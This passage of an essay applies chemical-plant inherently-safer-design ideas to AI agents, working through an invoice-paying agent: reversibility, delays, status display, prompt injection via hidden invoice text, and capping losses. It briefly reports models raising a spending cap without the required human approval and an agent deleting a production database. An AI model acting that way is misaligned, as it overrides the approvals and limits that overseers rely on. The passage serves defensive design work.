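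Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because many exam questions have one especially tempting wrong answer. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for each question's tempting answers and still found more agreement among 38 models than chance would produce. They also measured how differently two models wrote by testing how much software could compress their combined texts. The pairs that differed most had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs that differed least. A test like this would be a better way for a company to choose a second model than going by the developer's name.

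The figures in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) are more dramatic but less informative. The paper reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

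The most useful evidence for a company that wants a backup model comes from programming. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, then combined several programs by majority vote. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, which would have raised reliability to roughly 95%. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Knight and Leveson showed much earlier that programs written by separate human teams also often fail on the same inputs.

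A second model is therefore worth having, but a company can multiply the two failure rates only if the models' misses are independent. If each model independently misses 5% of forged invoices, 0.25% get past both. If the second model instead misses half of the forgeries that get past the first, 2.5% get past both, which is ten times as many.

Shared judgements can also spread a failure across many organizations. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the employers had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had no interview. Part of that difference is legitimate, because some applicants were a poor fit for the job. But an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way has few other chances of an interview.

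### Vessels that need no relief valve

Many pressure vessels have a relief valve that opens before the pressure can burst them. AIChE's checklist suggests making the vessel strong enough to withstand the pressure from the worst credible event, so that its safety does not depend on a valve.

*Incorporating Inherently Safer Technology into a Corporate Risk Management Program* (Downes, Prior and colleagues, 2020) describes a reactor that Honeywell built and operators fed from small vessels known as shot pots. These held so little that even a runaway reaction could not exceed the pressure the reactor was built for, so it didn't need an automatic temperature trip.

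The simplest way to get this kind of tolerance from an agent is to give it work in which a wrong answer does little harm. Suppose the invoice agent handles 300 invoices a day and gets three wrong. If it only sorts them into folders, a clerk has to move three files. If it pays them, and each is for £200, the company may lose £600. For work with higher stakes, tolerance depends on whether somebody can reverse the agent's actions.

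### What people can undo

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes.

| Class | What recovery requires | Example with invoices |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Looking up a supplier's address |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved earlier version | Editing a private note |
| Compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Placing an order that the seller will cancel for a £10 fee |
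| Hard to recover | Outside help or open-ended effort | Changing who can log in to the accounts |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists | Emailing a supplier's bank details to a stranger |

They applied the scheme to 536 tools that agents can use. In draft ratings made with AI assistance, they classed 115 of the 203 tools that change anything (57%) as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of these ratings, again with AI assistance, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a class that is harder to undo. The exact share is doubtful, but irreversible actions are clearly not rare.

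Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for full restoration. Somebody must have saved the complete earlier state, the person or agent making the repair must have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. Deleting an email from the "sent" folder fails the last condition, because the recipient may already have read it. Nobody can undo a payment once a fraudster has withdrawn it in cash, or recover a deleted file if no copy exists.

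Undoing a mistake can cause a new one. In one test, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the earlier saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other writer's change in every trial. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

Researchers have only recently begun to measure how well agents recover. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a June survey, found that 27 of 435 works dealt with rollback and that none of them measured recovery. In August, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) published *AgentRewind*, software that returns an agent to an earlier point in its work by restoring its files and its context, the text the model is working from. It also adds a note about what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, it raised the success rate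 of an agent running GPT-5.4 from 62.2% to 87.8%. The gain was smaller on an established set of tasks, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

When Zhuang and colleagues restored the context but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate without rewinding. The abandoned attempt had left changes in the files, but the agent's restored context no longer contained the steps that had made them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that the two are hard to keep consistent because software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point but can only partly reverse what the agent has done in the outside world. AgentRewind restores one folder of files and cannot undo a network request or a payment.

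The experiment also measured whether the agent finished its tasks, not whether rewinding prevented harm. A checking program notified the agent each time its work failed, which gave it a reason to rewind, but a company that has paid a forged invoice gets no such notice.

### Delayed commitment

If people can't reverse an action, they may be able to delay it. A Railway customer who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but the same deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. Eleven days before PocketOS lost its database, another customer had lost a volume this way. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the 48 hours applied only to the website.

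The delay therefore protected people using the website, while agents, which mostly use the programming interface, could delete data immediately. After the PocketOS case, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to both the website and the programming interface. Abdelwahab advises people to "make the destructive thing slow" and to make recovery fast.

A delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. People notice a missing production database within minutes, but they may not notice a wrong payment of £200 until the accounts close at the end of the quarter, long after a 48-hour delay has ended.

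### The valve's position and the command to close it

On some gate valves, the stem rises as the valve opens, so anybody walking past can see whether the valve is open. The operator of a remote valve relies on a display. AIChE recommends that the display show the valve's actual position as well as the signal sent to it. Otherwise, a valve stuck open can appear closed as soon as the operator presses the button to close it.

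An agent's statement that it has paid an invoice is like the signal, and the bank's ledger is like the valve's position. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) separates three events that the word "done" can conflate: the agent sent a request, the outside system made the change, and the change achieved what the user wanted. When an agent pays the wrong supplier, the first two events have happened but the third has not.

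Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, were tested on what happens when the outside system makes a change but its confirmation gets lost. Under normal conditions, they completed 79% of the tasks. When the confirmation was missing and the software around them simply retried failed requests, they recovered in only 21% of the trials they could otherwise complete. In 58% of all such trials the change happened twice, as when a customer pays twice for the same subscription renewal. When the failure came before the change, so that retrying was harmless, they recovered in 78%. The retrying software is partly responsible for the poor result, but the result also shows how much recovery depends on knowing whether an action has already happened.

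Two remedies improved recovery. The first, a form of error tolerance, gives every request a unique key, and the outside system ignores a second request with the same key. Recovery rose to 97% when every task had this protection. The second was to check the outside system before retrying, which raised recovery from 43% to 75% on four of the tasks. Checking worked only 26% of the time when the failure left a change half finished. Only one of the four systems both showed the agent what it had finished and let it continue from there.

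A company therefore needs records from the systems that an agent acts on, stored where the agent can't edit them. The company can only know that the agent's own account is accurate by comparing it with another source. The account may be accurate, as when the agent in Antipov's report admitted destroying the database. Displays can also make matters look worse than they are, as PocketOS found when its surviving backups appeared unavailable.

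Clear status includes knowing which person or program took an action. The agent's token was valid, so Railway's system handled the deletion as it would have handled one from an ordinary deployment script. If every agent had its own identity, investigators could trace its actions, and a hosting company could apply a longer delay to its deletions. Developers disclose little that would help. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 deployed agents, found that developers had published no internal safety test results for 25 of them. Most of the agents did not tell users or third parties by default that they were AI.

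### Inherent or passive?

Engineers disagree about how to classify some of these measures. The National Research Council uses the dike as its example of passive control, but Honeywell puts all limitation of effects under "moderate" and error tolerance under "simplify", which would make both inherent.

The strong vessel is the hardest case to classify. Some engineers call it inherently safer because its wall is a permanent part of the design, while others call it passive because the high pressure can still arise. The National Research Council describes the categories as lying along a spectrum.

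One way to narrow the disagreement is to ask whether the plant could run without the part in question. A tank can store liquid without a dike, so the dike is an addition, whereas thickening a reactor's wall changes a part the reactor already needs. The case for calling the vessel inherent is therefore stronger than the case for the dike, although corrosion can still thin the wall. The case for Honeywell's reactor is stronger than either, because the shot pots also limited how much energy a runaway could release.

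The same question applies to software. A rule that stops a test agent's login from changing production data is an added protection, like a dike, because the agent could still run its tests if someone deleted the rule. If the agent has no production login, no such rule is needed.

### Four measures for the invoice agent

Suppose the company tests new versions of its invoice agent before using them on live accounts, and considers four of these measures. The alternative to each measure is the same system without it.

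| Measure | Hazard | Does it shrink? | Worst case with every safeguard off | Who can undo the measure | Where the hazard may move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A login that opens only the test database | Destruction of live records during tests | Yes | No live records lost | An administrator, in minutes | To whoever stores the other logins |
| A second copy of the records that the agent cannot reach | Permanent loss of records | Yes, though engineers could dispute it | Loss of changes since the last copy | Whoever controls the copies | To data theft, since there are two copies to steal |
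| A 24-hour delay on payments | Wrong or fraudulent payments | No, it adds a barrier | The whole £400,000 | Whoever controls the setting | To suppliers who need the money sooner |
| The bank's ledger shown beside the agent's report | Wrong or fraudulent payments | No | The whole £400,000 | Any clerk who stops looking | To the clerk who has to spot the difference |

The second copy is a debatable example because somebody has to restore it, and that can fail. But the agent can't destroy a copy it can't reach, even if every alarm and instruction fails. The delay, by contrast, only helps if somebody cancels the payment before the money leaves the account.

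All four measures are easier to remove than a thick steel wall, and Honeywell's experience suggests that people may remove even a good design by accident. Years after the reactor was built, staff at the site considered feeding it directly, without the shot pots, to save labour. Nobody remembered why the shot pots were there. The process description, drawings and hazard study did not give the reason, and only a review of the project's inherent safety uncovered it. An administrator who widens an agent's inconveniently narrow login may also not know why it was made narrow.

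## One design worked through, and where the principles conflict

A company would normally use several of these measures together, and a measure that reduces one hazard can increase another. A hypothetical example with invented figures shows how this happens.

Suppose a company has a general agent that reads and sends its email and pays its suppliers from an account holding €2 million. About 40 invoices arrive each working day, averaging €400, so the agent normally pays out about €16,000 a day.

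### If the model could do anything

The worst-case ceiling depends on what the designer assumes about the model. David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, recommends a pessimistic assumption in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025). A language model predicts the next token from all the text it receives and doesn't separate instructions from data, so developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. They should expect the damage to be as bad as if an attacker had direct access to the model's tools. In practice, the designer assumes that the model could output anything. This also covers mistakes that no attacker caused, and the designer doesn't have to estimate how likely they are.

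On this assumption, the agent can lose the whole €2 million, perhaps in a single payment. EU rules on instant euro payments require banks to get the money into the recipient's account within 10 seconds. The agent can also forward any email it can read and make promises to customers in the company's name.

A thief would be more likely to hide text in an invoice to redirect a single payment, an attack that *A2AS* (2025) describes. People fall for similar tricks without any AI. *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2019) reports that one man obtained more than $120 million from two American internet companies. The companies owed the money to a real supplier, but emails that seemed to come from the supplier directed it to his accounts. IC3, the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime, puts losses from this kind of fraud at $3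 billion in 2025.

### Applying the four principles

**Substitute.** The company replaces the agent with an extractor, a model that reads an invoice and outputs only the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount. Ordinary code then makes the payment. David C passes on the rule that a model reading somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger who emails an invoice can request a payment but can't make one, and now the model can't make one either.

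The code takes the account number from the company's own supplier records, not from the invoice, and pays only suppliers listed in those records. This also avoids a common reading error. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (2025) tested general models on invoices and found that, on clean copies, they did significantly worse on the IBAN (international bank account number) than on the other fields.

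**Minimize.** Money is the inventory here, so the company keeps only about a day's worth where the code can access it. Each morning the payment account receives €20,000, which covers a normal day with some to spare. The rest stays in a main account that the code cannot log in to.

**Moderate.** The extractor receives only messages sent to a special address for invoices, which limits how much of the company's email the system could expose. The code makes payments once a day, in the afternoon, so that a clerk can look over the list first. The afternoon run is a safeguard and doesn't reduce the maximum harm the system could do.

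The extractor no longer has memory, tools or a way to send email, so the company can simplify the system by removing the filters that guarded them. The code also skips invoice numbers it has already paid, though an extractor that produces arbitrary output could always include a new number.

The table shows the most money that could be lost at each stage if the model's output is arbitrary and the supplier records are correct.

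| Design | Most that could go to a stranger | Most that could leave the account |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | €2 million | €2 million |
| Extractor that reads account numbers, and code that pays them | €2 million | €2 million |
| Extractor, and code that pays only suppliers on file | Nothing | €2 million |
| The same, with €20,000 a day in the account | Nothing | €20,000 a day |
| The same, if the payment code also fails | €20,000 a day | €20,000 a day |

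Replacing the general agent with a narrow model does not protect the money by itself. The supplier records keep the money from going to strangers, but only while the code works. The small account limits the loss even if an attacker takes over both the model and the code.

Because the limit is daily, the company can lose €20,000 for every working day that nobody notices the problem. That is €420,000 if a clerk finds it after a month of 21 working days, and the full €2 million after 100. The company can do better by treating the account like a petty cash tin. Instead of an automatic transfer every morning, a clerk checks the previous day's payments and replaces only what went on genuine invoices. If the clerk is ill or forgets, the account runs out of money, and the total loss cannot exceed €20,000. A careless clerk can still refill it without looking, but has to make only one decision a day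 instead of 40.

### A limit and a balance

The company could have left the €2 million where it was and set a daily limit of €20,000. The limit would only be a safeguard, because someone could get past it by changing a setting.

Under European Union rules, a bank must let customers set a limit on their instant payments and change it at any time before they place an order. If an order exceeds the limit, the bank must refuse it and tell the customer how to change the limit. Software that holds the customer's login may therefore be able to raise its own limit by following the bank's instructions. The limit also applies only to instant payments, so it might not cover ordinary transfers.

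Models sometimes raise such limits. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models more invoices than a software spending cap allowed. Nine of them raised the cap in at least one run, although a person was supposed to approve any increase.

With the small account, the bank checks that the money is there before it sends an instant payment. The balance is also only a number in a bank's computer, but the payment code can't raise it, because that takes a transfer from an account its login can't reach. This protection disappears if the payment account has an overdraft, draws automatically on the main account, or shares a login with it. The company has to check for all three before it quotes €20,000 as its ceiling.

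### What the redesign leaves

Email can still leak even though the extractor can't send messages. Copies of invoices may remain in its logs, and if the model runs on another company's servers, every invoice goes there too. A thief with the mailbox password can read the email without using the model.

Bills can go unpaid because arbitrary output includes no output, or €4 in place of €400, and an unpaid supplier may stop deliveries. The old agent could fail in this way too, but the redesign adds new causes. An invoice for €35,000 is too large for the account, and one from a new supplier has no entry in the records, so both have to wait for a clerk.

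A genuine supplier can still receive too much, or send a bill for goods that never arrived.

Fraudsters can also target the supplier records. European banks now have to check whether the payee's name matches the account and warn the payer if it doesn't. This check would catch many frauds, but probably not the Lithuanian one, because the thief had registered a company with the same name as the real supplier and opened accounts in that name. In the redesigned system, a thief using the same method could take at most €20,000 a day through the payment code, though a clerk paying a large invoice from the main account could lose far more.

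### When the principles conflict

Chemical engineers have long faced similar conflicts, as two of Hendershot's examples show. Carbon dioxide can replace a toxic, flammable solvent only when it is supercritical, a dense state that requires temperatures above 31°C and pressures above about 73 times atmospheric, so substituting makes moderating harder. Making water-based paint reduces a fire hazard, but the manufacturer then depends on a procedure, because someone has to remember to add biocide.

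Even minimizing can make a design less safe in some ways. *Inherently Safer Design and Chemical Plant Security and Safety* (Hendershot and Berger, 2006) describes a small continuous reactor that replaced a large batch one. The smaller reactor holds much less material, but it can be considered less safe in how it responds to disturbances, such as a feed pump losing power. Kletz's preference for bungalows also has exceptions, since many people in New Orleans survived the flooding after Hurricane Katrina by fleeing to upper floors or attics.

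In the invoice system, the first conflict is between using a less capable model and reading invoices accurately. A smaller model tends to be less reliable at each step. If it reads 98% of invoices correctly instead of 99.5%, the company has about 200 errors instead of 50 in a year of 250 working days.

The conflict is milder for narrow work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on reading cheques, and small models fine-tuned for the task matched or beat commercial systems at finding the date. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older general model, found nearly every correct date but returned more than twice as many wrong ones. The fine-tuned models had learned to copy only the date that mattered, rather than everything that looked like one. Very small models, with fewer than a billion parameters, lagged even at naming the bank, the easiest field.

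The redesign also removes most of the reason to prefer a weak model. The extractor can output only a name, a number and an amount, so a more capable model in the same position can't steal more money than a less capable one. The company can choose whichever model reads invoices best, but it should still consider where the model runs. A large model is more likely to need somebody else's servers, which increases the risk of a leak.

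The second conflict is that replacing one agent with several narrow tools adds interfaces, the points where one part passes its results to another. Suppose a German supplier bills "1.250 €", meaning one thousand two hundred and fifty euros. If the extractor copies the figure exactly and the code treats the dot as a decimal point, the supplier receives €1.25, even though neither part is faulty by itself.

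Chains of language models can lose a great deal this way. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports losses of up to 40 percentage points of accuracy at the interfaces. In the financial analysis pipelines studied in *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), each agent received only the previous agent's text, without the original documents. Adding a check at the end reduced the share of false claims that survived only from 60.7% to 58.4%, because the earlier steps had destroyed the information needed to verify them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a similar result, in which a flawed first plan was the best predictor of failure and later agents corrected few earlier errors.

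The redesigned system has only one model, and its code doesn't rephrase anything, so its losses should be smaller. But the company should still apply the same remedy by checking the amount as soon as the extractor reads it, for example against the original order, and keeping the invoice attached to the payment so that the clerk can compare them.

The third conflict is that a smaller account would take more of the clerk's attention. Cutting the daily sum to €10,000 would halve the ceiling, but the company owes about €16,000 a day, so the clerk would have to pay about 15 invoices a day from the main account. With more approvals, the clerk would give less attention to each one, which is the approval fatigue that Anthropic measured. The smallest possible account is therefore not the safest, because it limits the loss that software could cause but sends more payments through a tired person with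 access to nearly €2 million.

### How process engineers decide

Process engineers don't expect one design to be best in every respect. Writing in AIChE's magazine, Hendershot thought it unlikely that any technology would ever be inherently safer with respect to all hazards. Under the Homeland Security definition, reprinted in the National Research Council's *The Concepts of Inherently Safer Processes and Assessment* (2012), engineers handle such cases by judging each hazard separately, considering the whole life cycle of the design, and asking whether risk has passed from one group of people to another.

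Some hazards of the invoice system decrease and others increase, so a single safety score would hide the differences. Theft through the software falls sharply, and the model can reach much less email. Unpaid bills probably become more common, and the supplier records matter more.

Considering the system's whole life cycle reveals problems that are easy to miss on the first day. Somebody has to check the supplier records when the company loads them. As the business grows, somebody will want to raise the €20,000. The company also has to cancel the old agent's login to the €2 million, or the dangerous system will remain alongside the safer one. Hendershot and Berger worry that a legal requirement for inherently safer technology would encourage people to choose a design once and then stop thinking about it.

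Risk can also shift to people who are less able to deal with it. A plant with a smaller tank may need more deliveries, and the National Research Council notes that emergency crews along the road usually know less about a given chemical than the plant's own staff, who handle only a few chemicals. In the invoice example, small suppliers are the most exposed to late payment, and they had no say in the design.

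Someone still has to decide which hazards matter most. The National Research Council found that none of the alternatives for the Bayer pesticide plant was best in every category. The process Bayer chose meant storing more methyl isocyanate near the plant's neighbours, but it produced considerably less wastewater, which protected the local water supply. An owner might accept a small risk of a harmful spill to avoid a much larger risk of fire, while the neighbours might not. Employees who want to keep their jobs could fall in between. Indexes that combine hazards hide these judgements in their weights. The Council suggested decision methods in which each group gives its priorities and the weights are stated openly.

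Hendershot and Berger, who represented the industry's safety body, preferred to leave the choice to the engineers who know each process rather than to regulators. Engineers are best placed to work out what could happen, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk the neighbours should accept.

### What an AI designer lacks

A plant designer can start from an official list of questions. Contra Costa County in California requires hazardous plants to consider inherently safer options, and Contra Costa Health's *Inherently Safer Systems Checklist* (2024) is meant to get engineers to consider avoiding hazards before they add protective equipment. OWASP's lists are perhaps the closest equivalent for AI agents, but they cover security and don't include hazards such as a supplier going unpaid.

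Plant designers also have established ways of searching for hazards. One newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats a system as a set of controllers, lists the unsafe actions each could take, and traces their possible causes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) says people have only recently started applying it to the most advanced AI systems.

Some harms from AI systems also lack a unit of measurement. The designer of the invoice system could calculate a maximum loss because money is counted in euros and a bank won't send an instant payment that the account can't cover. There is no similar figure for leaked email. For a toxic release, process engineers can at least look up how toxic the substance is and estimate how far a cloud of it would travel.

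The AI designer also tends to join the process late, since a company that buys a finished model had no part in deciding what it learned. The supplier may later replace the model with a new version, whereas the boiling point of cyclohexane stays the same. After such a change, the €20,000 ceiling would still hold, because its calculation did not depend on the model, but the company would have to measure the error rate again.
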